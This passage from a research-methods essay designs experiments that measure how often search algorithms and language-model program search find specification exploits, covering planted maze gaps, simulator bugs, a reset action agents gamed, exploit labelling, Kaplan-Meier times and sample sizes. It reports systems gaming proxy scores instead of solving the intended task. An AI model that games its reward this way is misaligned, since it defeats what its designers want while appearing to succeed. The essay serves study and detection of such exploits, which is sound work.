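Random sampling also shows how rare the exploit is. But unlike the other algorithms, it doesn't mutate earlier candidates, so comparing it with objective-driven search mixes the effect of selection with the effect of mutation. Lehman and Stanley's control, which chose parents at random, would separate the two.

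The short runs test whether restarting is enough to provide the variety. Mouret and Clune note that objective-driven searches for soft robots produced different bodies in different runs but mostly similar ones within a run. MAP-Elites might therefore beat one long run without beating ten short ones. If a share q of short runs finds the exploit, the chance that at least one of k short runs finds it is

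1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose 30% of runs with 250,000 evaluations find the exploit, but only 5% of runs with 25,000 do. Ten short runs use as many evaluations as one long run, and the chance that at least one of them finds the exploit is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The short runs are therefore the better use of the same budget, even though each is less likely to succeed. Oved and colleagues cite their own related study of language-model search, in which the method that appeared to win depended on whether the budget went to more runs or longer ones.

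Of the six, only MAP-Elites with an irrelevant descriptor has no precedent in the literature search. It keeps the cells, the archive and the random choice of parents, but sorts robots by something unrelated to what they do. If it finds the exploit as often as ordinary MAP-Elites, sorting by behaviour doesn't explain the advantage, which probably comes from storing many candidates and selecting among them less strictly.

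The irrelevant descriptor could be two extra numbers that each robot inherits with small mutations and that have no effect on how it drives. Children then land near their parents in the archive, as in ordinary MAP-Elites, and a poor robot can survive for a while in its own part of the archive. In the retina experiment, for example, most of the stored networks descended from parents nearby in the archive, and none of the sampled ones came from a parent more than halfway across. Inherited numbers are better than giving each new robot two random ones, because a robot's children could then land anywhere, and one good robot's descendants would soon fill the archive.

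These arms don't fully answer the objection that diversity-driven search receives more information than a single score provides, so an optional seventh arm could select on separate parts of the score. For a maze, Boldi and Spector suggest the distance to the goal along each axis, the total distance travelled and the number of turns. If a neural network produces the descriptor, they also recommend training it once beforehand and using it for every algorithm. Otherwise one search might win because it happened to collect better training data.

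### Keeping the rest equal

All six algorithms should use the same encoding, because the fooling-image experiments showed how much an encoding can matter. A network with a fixed structure would suit all of them. Mutation would add random noise to the network's weights, and for a given seed every algorithm would start from the same random networks. Random sampling would draw its later networks from the same distribution as the starting ones.

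Sharing a mutation rate is less clearly fair, because Gomes and colleagues found that novelty search does best with somewhat lower rates than objective-driven search. The main comparison could use one common rate, so that the causes of any difference are easier to identify. A second comparison could give each algorithm its own best settings. If one algorithm's lead disappeared after tuning, that would show the lead depended on the shared settings.

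For the tuned comparison, each algorithm should get the same number of pilot evaluations. The experimenter could try 20 random combinations of settings per algorithm, with three runs each, and then give the best three combinations ten new runs each, for a total of 90 runs per algorithm. Novelty search has more settings than objective-driven search, so the same number of trials covers them less thoroughly, but giving it more trials would favor it. The pilots should use the patched maze and score settings by how often the search reaches the real goal. Scoring them by exploits would tune the algorithms to the result that the experiment is supposed to test.

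The new runs matter because a setting can win by luck. In Metoyer's study, the three best candidates from CMA-ES, the objective-driven optimiser, all scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower on new random seeds, while the three best from random search all scored slightly higher. Every CMA-ES finalist had initially scored above every random-search finalist, but the new scores reversed that order. Metoyer suspects that picking the best of many noisy scores inflated the CMA-ES results, but notes that this doesn't explain why the random-search scores rose.

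### Evaluations, compute or tokens

In the maze, every trial lasts the same time, so matching the number of evaluations is reasonable. But this ignores the computing time used by the search itself. Novelty search has to find each candidate's nearest neighbours, whereas MAP-Elites only looks up one cell. This difference hardly matters if a simulation takes minutes, but in a fast maze it could be a noticeable share of the total computing time. The experiment should match evaluations and also report computing time.

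For walking robots, simulated seconds seem a better budget than evaluations if a trial ends when the robot falls, since falling may itself be the exploit. Suppose a walker uses the full 15 simulated seconds and a faller only 3. A search that produces mostly fallers could then run up to five times as many trials in the same simulated time, so it would look slower if budgets were matched on evaluations rather than simulated seconds.

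With language models, the budget should be measured in tokens, because the number used per program varies so much between methods. Model calls are a poor substitute. Oved and colleagues found that each new program took between 1.3 and 1.8 calls on average, depending on the method, and the calls also varied in length. The budget must also include failed attempts. On Cloudcast, 38% of the independent samples returned an error and no score, and leaving them out would have made sampling appear to use far fewer tokens than it did.

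Whatever unit the budget is measured in, the result may depend on when the runs stop. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) compared fuzzers, programs that feed altered inputs to software until it crashes. Angora typically found one planted bug in about 100 seconds, while AFL found it only in the week-long runs, after about three days. In a one-day experiment, AFL would have seemed unable to find that bug. Time to first exploit is therefore worth reporting across the whole budget, not just at the end.

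### Planted bugs and real ones

Bundt and colleagues also provide the best evidence on whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 pieces of software containing planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many of the planted bugs but none of the 50 or more publicly reported bugs that programmers had accidentally introduced in the same software.

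The set-up partly explains the contrast. Most of the real bugs needed a memory checker that the researchers hadn't switched on, and some could occur only with different command-line settings. But location also seems to matter. In the three programs that had both kinds of bug, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers reached easily, while two real bugs that the researchers examined closely were at least two functions away.

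Planted bugs can also suit one method by accident. Many of these bugs were triggered by a particular number in the input, and that number was visible in the program's code. When the researchers gave AFL a list of such numbers, it found 655 of the 861 planted bugs, up from 15. The equivalent in the maze would be a MAP-Elites grid whose cells happen to line up with the gap. Shifting the grid by a random amount in each run would reduce that risk.

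Of the planted exploits, the near gap is the easiest to criticize as too easy to find. The far gap partly addresses this criticism, but the experimenter still chose its location and knew which algorithms would be looking for it. The experiment therefore needs a second stage with real bugs before we can conclude much about ordinary use.

*Magma* (2020), a collection for testing fuzzers, shows how to build one. Its developers took 118 real bugs from old versions of seven widely used programs and put them back into the latest versions. *The Impact of Magma* (2026) explains that they did this by identifying the changes that fixed each bug and undoing them. Because one update may fix several bugs, the developers had to separate the fixes to avoid restoring a bug by mistake.

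The same method could work for a robot simulator with a public history of changes. Suitable bugs would include errors like those in Sims's and Cheney's work, such as a collision that adds energy or a time step that is too long. An experimenter would undo one fix at a time and use the current simulator as the patched version. Running a robot in both versions gives a rough check on whether its success depends on the bug, because a robot that walks properly should still cover much of the distance in the patched version. Somebody would probably have to collect the bugs first.

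An experimenter can't choose where a real exploit lies, so they have to measure the two factors from the maze. They can check whether an exploit lies on the slope by tracing an exploiting robot's ancestors to see whether their scores kept rising. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of four stored networks and found that these lineages had often passed through many parts of the archive. The experimenter can still control visibility by choosing the descriptor. If a bug affects only tiny robots, a descriptor based on body size would show the exploit, but one based on the path travelled might not.

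Real bugs introduce a bias of their own. Bundt and colleagues warn that known bugs may favour methods similar to those that found them. Many known simulator bugs were probably found when objective-driven search, the most common kind, exploited them. These bugs would favour objective-driven search much as the published anecdotes do. Bugs that developers found by reading the code or from crash reports would be better, and the experiment should report the results for them separately.

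### A preregistered study as a template

Metoyer's study is a good model for organising the experiment, though it didn't compare how well searches find exploits. He first chose the tasks, then searched for a reward, and finally tested the selected rewards on new seeds. Before the search produced any results, he published a time-stamped plan that fixed the code, settings, seeds and every later test. He recorded subsequent changes in dated amendments, none of which he classed as a change to the science.

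CMA-ES and random search each tried 120 candidate rewards to find one that would help an agent learn. Each candidate was used to train six agents, three on each of two tasks, and the three best candidates from each method were each used to train another 20. That makes 1,560 training runs, 780 per method. The random candidates were drawn and published in advance, so nobody could replace an unlucky set.

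Metoyer added the reset action only after the search. In each episode, the four needs, h₁ to h₄, started at 0.5, and the reward paid the agent for reducing

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

where the weights w₁ to w₄ came from the search. Resetting the needs to zero on the first step pays the whole starting value of V, which for the reward that CMA-ES selected was

(0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) × 0.5² ≈ 0.64

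Metoyer predicted the collapse in learning because this value was positive. With the reset, the mean learning area (the success rate averaged over training) fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and only 4 of 20 agents learned to solve the task, compared with all 20 without the reset.

The reset didn't yield especially high rewards. Agents with it earned an average of 0.637 per episode from their needs, while agents without it earned 0.592 and usually the reward for solving the task as well. Agents probably favored the reset because it gave reward immediately and took almost no learning. In the maze, the designers should deliberately choose how much the gap scores relative to the goal. If both score the same, neither has an advantage once a search has found both. A second version could make the gap score slightly more.

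Metoyer also reports a measure that didn't work. His plan classed agents as exploiting the reset if, among other things, they pressed it more than once per episode late in training. The agents easily met this criterion, but they were pressing the reset on only 7.9% of steps at that stage, less often than the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. Any threshold for the maze should first be tested on random sampling.

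The main change needed to study how searches find exploits is that the bug has to be present from the start. It could still be useful to add a test that switches the bug on after the runs in the patched maze and lets each search continue for a short time. This would measure how quickly a search exploits a bug that appears late, for example after a software update. MAP-Elites may already have a robot at the back of the gap, stored in its own cell, whereas objective-driven search may still have to find one.

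Metoyer's most important warning is that one result per search method can't rank the methods. CMA-ES and random search each ran only once and supplied one reward. On a task that neither search had used, the CMA-ES reward produced a mean learning area of 0.457 and the random-search reward 0.298, a statistically significant difference with 20 agents per reward. Training more agents would measure those two rewards more precisely, but it wouldn't show what a second run of either search would have found.

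The same applies to the maze. Ten thousand robots from one MAP-Elites archive count as one run, however carefully the experimenter tests them, so the whole search has to be repeated from new seeds. That would have been affordable for Metoyer's study, where the provider billed about $22 for the search stage. Running both searches 20 times would have cost roughly $440.

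## Measuring exploit discovery: labels, times, counts and sample size

Each run of the maze experiment produces 250,000 robots, and the comparison depends on correctly identifying the exploits among them. This is easy in the maze, where a robot is an exploit if its recorded distance from the goal is under five units but its real distance isn't. There is no exact check for real bugs in a walking-robot simulator, so every labelling method will mislabel some robots. A single wrong label can change a run's measured time to first exploit.

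### Three ways to label an exploit

One way to identify exploits is to look for candidates that score high on the proxy but low on a hidden measure of the intended objective. Zhao and colleagues used hidden tests as this measure, and they point out that a finite set of tests can't prove a program correct, so some exploits will pass. The hidden measure can also be too strict and mislabel acceptable solutions as exploits. For example, if it requires a robot to alternate its feet, a robot that hops to the finish will fail, although the designer might have accepted hopping.

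Another way to check a candidate is to replay it in the repaired simulator and see whether its score falls sharply. Replay misses any exploit of a bug that nobody has repaired. It can also mislabel a legitimate walker as an exploit, because a small change in how the simulator handles ground contact may be enough to make the robot lose its balance. Replaying some walkers known to be legitimate in both versions would show how often this happens.

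Replaying also takes a lot of work if it starts after the runs have finished. Oved and colleagues remark after their audit that storing one number per candidate during the search would have made every rerun unnecessary.

People can also judge the candidates by watching videos of them. The reviewers shouldn't know which algorithm produced each robot, and the videos from all the algorithms should be mixed in random order. Reviewers will disagree about borderline cases, so two people should judge each video separately, with a third to settle disagreements. They will still miss exploits they can't see, such as a bug that adds a little energy at each step.

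A language model could do some of the reviewing when the candidates are programs. Zhao and colleagues cite the *EvilGenie* benchmark, on which language models detected exploits better than hidden tests did. They also cite TRACE, a collection of 517 recorded coding sessions, on which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the exploits. A newer model may do better, but its error rate would need checking against human labels.

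Watching every video from one run, at 30 seconds each, would take about 2,100 hours, so an automatic label has to make the first selection. If the label wrongly flags even one candidate in 10,000, a run with no exploits would have about 25 false alarms, the first after roughly 10,000 evaluations. Every algorithm would then seem to find an exploit at about that point. Reviewers can prevent this by checking each run's flagged candidates in order, from the earliest, until they confirm a real exploit.

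Missed exploits can distort the comparison by making novelty search look less prone to exploits than it is. Suppose the label flags each exploit with a probability of one half. Objective-driven search makes hundreds of near-copies of a successful exploit, so the label will flag one of them almost at once. Novelty search may produce only three before exploring other behaviors, and the label has a one in eight chance of missing all three. Reviewers should therefore also watch a random sample of each algorithm's high-scoring candidates that the label did not flag.

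### Why every candidate needs a label

Researchers normally look at what a search returns, and some searches return far more than others. Suppose that objective-driven search and MAP-Elites both evaluate a robot that travels three metres by toppling, far enough to count as an exploit, and that both later find a walker that travels five. Objective-driven search drops the toppler within a few generations and returns the walker. MAP-Elites keeps the toppler in its own cell of the archive. Anyone who browses the results will conclude that MAP-Elites found the exploit and the other search didn't.

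An archive gives researchers more chances to notice an exploit, but they can also overlook it among thousands of other entries. Neither effect is related to how often the algorithm evaluates exploits.

A complete log of candidates solves this problem too, as long as the researchers apply the same label to every entry. Each line needs the run, the evaluation number, the parent, the proxy score, the hidden measurements and the descriptor. At 100 bytes a line, the 180 million evaluations of the maze experiment would take about 18 gigabytes. The log doesn't have to store the robots if it records the random seed of each mutation, because a program can then rebuild any robot from its ancestors.

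### Times, including the runs that found nothing

The time to first exploit ends when a run first evaluates an exploit, not when the exploit enters an archive or becomes the highest-scoring solution. If a run ends without an exploit, its time is censored, meaning we know only that it is longer than the run.

Suppose ten runs of MAP-Elites have a budget of 250,000 evaluations each. Seven find an exploit, after 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 90,000, 120,000, 150,000 and 180,000 evaluations. Two use up their budget without finding one, and one crashes after 60,000 evaluations, also without finding one. Counting the crashed run as a failure would be wrong, because it might have found an exploit later. Discarding it would waste the information that one run lasted 60,000 evaluations without an exploit.

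The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, keeps exactly that much of the crashed run. Each time a run finds an exploit, the method multiplies the share of runs without one by

1 − d / r

where r is the number of runs that were still going without an exploit just before that moment, and d is the number that found one then.

| Evaluations | Event | Runs still going without an exploit (r) | Estimated share without an exploit |
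|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Exploit | 10 | 0.90 |
| 30,000 | Exploit | 9 | 0.80 |
| 40,000 | Exploit | 8 | 0.70 |
| 60,000 | Crash | 7 | 0.70 |
| 90,000 | Exploit | 6 | 0.58 |
| 120,000 | Exploit | 5 | 0.47 |
| 150,000 | Exploit | 4 | 0.35 |
| 180,000 | Exploit | 3 | 0.23 |
| 250,000 | Budget ends | 2 | 0.23 |

The crash doesn't change the estimated share of runs without an exploit, but it reduces r, so every later exploit lowers that share by slightly more. An estimated 77% of runs find an exploit within the budget. The median time to an exploit is 120,000 evaluations, when the share without one first falls below one half.

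Now suppose ten runs of objective-driven search find exploits after 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 evaluations, and the other seven find none. Up to 40,000 evaluations the two algorithms have identical records, and after that only MAP-Elites finds anything. Averaging the successful runs gives the opposite impression:

| Summary | Objective-driven search | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|
| Average over successful runs only | 30,000 | 90,000 |
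| Estimated share of runs with an exploit by 250,000 | 30% | 77% |
| Median time to first exploit | More than 250,000 | 120,000 |
| Average time without an exploit, up to 250,000 | 184,000 | 130,000 |

In the first row, MAP-Elites' average discovery time is three times that of objective-driven search only because MAP-Elites kept finding exploits late in the run, when objective-driven search found none. An algorithm could therefore improve its average by stopping early. Lehman and Stanley's hard-map averages, which leave out the failed runs, have the same weakness.

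The last row is the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve. When every censored run lasts the full budget, this area equals the average time with each failed run counted as the full budget, which seems to be the calculation Gravina and colleagues used. It is a reasonable summary as long as the report also gives the evaluation limit. If the seven unsuccessful objective-driven runs had continued to 500,000 evaluations and still found nothing, the figure would have risen from 184,000 to 359,000 with the same algorithm.

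Kaplan-Meier also assumes that censoring is unrelated to how close a run was to an exploit. A crash might break this assumption. If a robot gains so much speed from a bug that a number overflows and the simulator stops, the crash is a sign of an exploit, and researchers should inspect the last candidate before treating the run as censored.

### When two exploits are the same

To count distinct exploits, researchers need a rule for deciding when two candidates use the same one. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. On the taxi task in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, MDPFuzz ranked below random testing by number of failing inputs but above it by variety, with the final states of its failures up to 50% farther apart.

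A sensible rule is to count two candidates as using the same specification exploit if the same narrow repair stops both. Sims's falling and somersaulting creatures then count as one exploit, because letting each body settle before measuring its speed stops both. Krcah's towers and pole-vaulters count as two, because his new score stopped the towers but not the pole-vaulters. The 69 top programs in the transaction-scheduling audit count as one, although their code differed.

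The rule depends on how narrow the repairs are. A limit on body height would have stopped both the towers and the pole-vaulters, so they would have counted as one exploit. Whoever writes the repairs should therefore try the smallest change first, without knowing which algorithm found which exploit. Some candidates may use two bugs at once and still work after either repair alone. These need a separate label, or the count will depend on which repair someone tried first.

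### Estimating what no run found

Ten runs might find six distinct exploits and leave others undiscovered. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many insect species in a rainforest they haven't caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzers, treating each input as a caught insect and each new path through the program's code as a species.

The methods rest on the idea that species seen only once or twice carry nearly all the information about the species nobody has seen. Let n be the number of samples, S the number of species found so far, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample is a new species is

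U = f₁ / n

The Chao1 estimate of the total number of species, including those not yet seen, is

S + ((n − 1) / n) · f₁² / (2f₂)

If no species has turned up exactly twice, f₁(f₁ − 1) / 2 replaces the last fraction. Chao1 is designed as a lower bound, because a sample can't reveal how many extremely rare species there are.

Böhme's main example is a week of fuzzing on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading image files. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths. It had taken 447 of these once and 70 twice. The chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore about 447 / 63.6 million, or one in 142,000. The Chao1 estimate of unseen paths was 447² / (2 × 70) ≈ 1,427, which gave a total of about 6,371, so the fuzzer seemed to have found 78% of all paths.

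The example also shows why it's unwise to stop a search just because it hasn't found anything new for a while. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had gone about 18 minutes without finding a new path. At 24 hours, it had gone only 31 seconds, although the estimated chance of a new path had fallen to about a ninth of its earlier value.

By the end of the week, however, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The 12-hour estimate had been almost 1,000 too high, which should rarely happen with a lower bound.

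The likely cause is that Good-Turing and Chao1 assume independent samples and a fixed probability for each species. This fuzzer saves inputs that reach new code and mutates them further, so the probabilities change during a campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call the resulting error adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, and they developed new estimators to deal with it. In the 2018 experiments, with ten campaigns on each of six programs, estimates after one minute ranged from about a tenth of the later figure to seven times that figure. By 48 hours, the estimates for all six programs were within 10% of it. But one campaign levelled off at about 2,000 paths and then jumped to 2,500 after some 65 hours, so even a long flat stretch doesn't mean that discovery has ended.

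Earlier evaluations found that the estimators tend to underestimate for this kind of fuzzer. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test whether coverage feedback causes this by running fuzzers with and without it.

Searches that breed from exploits would fit the assumptions even less well. Once objective-driven search finds an exploit, it produces thousands of copies, so hardly any exploits are seen only once or twice. If none is seen exactly once (f₁ = 0), Good-Turing estimates no chance of finding a new one, even if the search has only stopped exploring other regions. Novelty search avoids repeating itself, so its rare exploits stay rare and the same formula suggests that many more remain. Estimates based on the candidates within a run would therefore partly measure how each algorithm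 breeds.

Treating each whole run as one sample avoids most of this. Runs from different random seeds are independent, and each has the same chance of finding a given exploit as long as the settings and budget stay the same. Then n is the number of runs, f₁ the number of exploits that only one run found, and f₂ the number that exactly two runs found. (Statisticians call this version Chao2.)

Suppose 40 runs of MAP-Elites find nine distinct exploits, four of them in only one run each and two in exactly two. The estimated total is

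9 + (39 / 40) · 4² / (2 × 2) = 12.9

so at least four more exploits probably remain within this algorithm's reach. The estimate is fragile. If a forty-first look at the labels showed that one of the two exploits with two sightings really had three, f₂ would drop to 1 and the total would rise to 16.8. Any such figure needs a confidence interval, and with so few exploits the interval will be wide.

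Good-Turing needs an adjustment here because a run can find several new exploits at once. In that case, the formula gives the expected number of new exploits in the next run (4 / 40 = 0.1), which is larger than the chance of finding any. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary program in which the hundredth input reaches a long stretch of unvisited code. The Good-Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1. They build on a method that counts the samples containing at least one species found in no other sample, and its estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. If the four exploits in the example came from three runs, this method puts the estimated chance that the next run finds a new exploit at 3 / 40, or 7.5%.

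An estimate of this kind covers only what one algorithm can find with one budget, as Böhme stresses for fuzzers. If the estimated total in the same simulator is five exploits for objective-driven search and 13 for MAP-Elites, both estimates can be correct. The simulator may contain more than 13 exploits, most of which objective-driven search can't find with its budget.

Planting exploits would let researchers check the estimates against a known total. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) plan to test twelve estimators on generated programs in which they know how much code an input can reach. A maze with ten planted gaps would allow the same test for exploits. For real programs, whose true total is unknown, the researchers propose changing the sample size and checking whether the estimate changes. With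 40 runs, that means combining them into 20 pairs and recalculating the estimate. A large change would be a warning, though agreement wouldn't prove the estimate right.

### How many runs are enough

The usual calculation starts from two guesses, the shares p₁ and p₂ of runs that find an exploit with each algorithm. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of runs per algorithm is

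n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two shares. To tell 20% from 40%, the first term in the brackets is 1.96 × √0.42 ≈ 1.27 and the second is 0.84 × √0.40 ≈ 0.53. Their sum squared is about 3.25, and dividing by 0.2² = 0.04 gives about 82 runs after rounding up.

| Shares of runs with an exploit | Runs needed per algorithm |
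|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | 39 |
| 20% and 40% | 82 |
| 18% and 36% | 95 |
| 2.5% and 5% | 906 |

The 40 runs per set in the maze design are thus enough to detect a very large difference, such as 20% against 50%, but too few to detect a doubling from 20%. The last row starts from the rate in the transaction-scheduling audit, where 3 of 120 runs ended on an exploit. In the study by Oved and colleagues, 40 runs of one method on one task used 194 million tokens on average. At that rate, each method would need about 4.4 billion tokens for 906 runs.

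Comparing search algorithms takes far fewer runs on a task where exploits are more common. In the same audit, 18% of runs on the PRISM scheduling task ended on an exploit, and detecting a doubling of that rate would take 95 runs per method. A rare exploit may matter more in practice, but few groups could do enough runs to compare search algorithms on it.

Finding no exploits in 40 runs also leaves room for a true rate of up to about 7.2% (a one-sided 95% bound). If the true rate is p, the chance that all 40 runs miss is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is 5% at that bound. The two geometry problems in the audit had 240 exploit-free runs between them, which lowers the bound to about 1.2% if both problems have the same rate.

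Labelling errors increase the number of runs needed. If the label misses 30% of the runs with an exploit, true shares of 20% and 40% appear as 14% and 28%, and the requirement rises from 82 runs to 132. Testing several comparisons also increases the number of runs needed. The maze design has six comparisons between algorithms, and dividing the 5% error rate equally among them raises the requirement from 82 runs to 126. One comparison should therefore be the main one, with the others reported as secondary.

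### What to register in advance

Many of these choices could change the result, and a researcher who makes them after seeing the data can pick the version that looks best. A dated public plan, like Metoyer's, prevents this. Attanayake and colleagues also state in advance what each outcome would mean. If the estimates with and without feedback agree at the chosen point, the researchers will treat that as evidence that feedback caused the earlier error and that waiting corrects it. If the estimates disagree, either the estimators are unreliable or the waiting rule is wrong, and longer runs should help show which.

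A plan for the maze could be short:

- Primary outcome: the share of runs that evaluate the far-gap exploit within the budget, for MAP-Elites against one long objective-driven search, with a descriptor that shows the gap. Time to first exploit, distinct exploits and the near gap are secondary.
- Budget: 250,000 evaluations per run and 82 runs per algorithm, which makes 41 million evaluations for the main comparison.
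- Labelling rule: the score thresholds, the repaired scoring program, the instructions for reviewers and the rule for when two exploits are the same.
- Stopping rule: every run uses its whole budget, even after it finds the exploit or the goal. Nobody compares the algorithms until all the runs have finished, and crashed runs count as censored.
- Against the hypothesis that diversity multiplies exploits: the 95% confidence interval for MAP-Elites' lead lies entirely below 20 percentage points.
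- Against the hypothesis that diversity reduces exploits: the same interval lies entirely above zero.
- Against the hypothesis that the kind of search makes no difference: the algorithms still differ clearly when the comparison uses only runs that filled about the same number of cells. If no such runs exist, the experiment hasn't tested this hypothesis.

With 82 runs per algorithm and shares near 30%, the interval extends about 14 points on either side of the observed difference. An observed lead of 10 points would therefore give an interval from about −4 to 24, which would not be evidence against either of the first two hypotheses. The plan should commit the researchers to reporting such a result that way.
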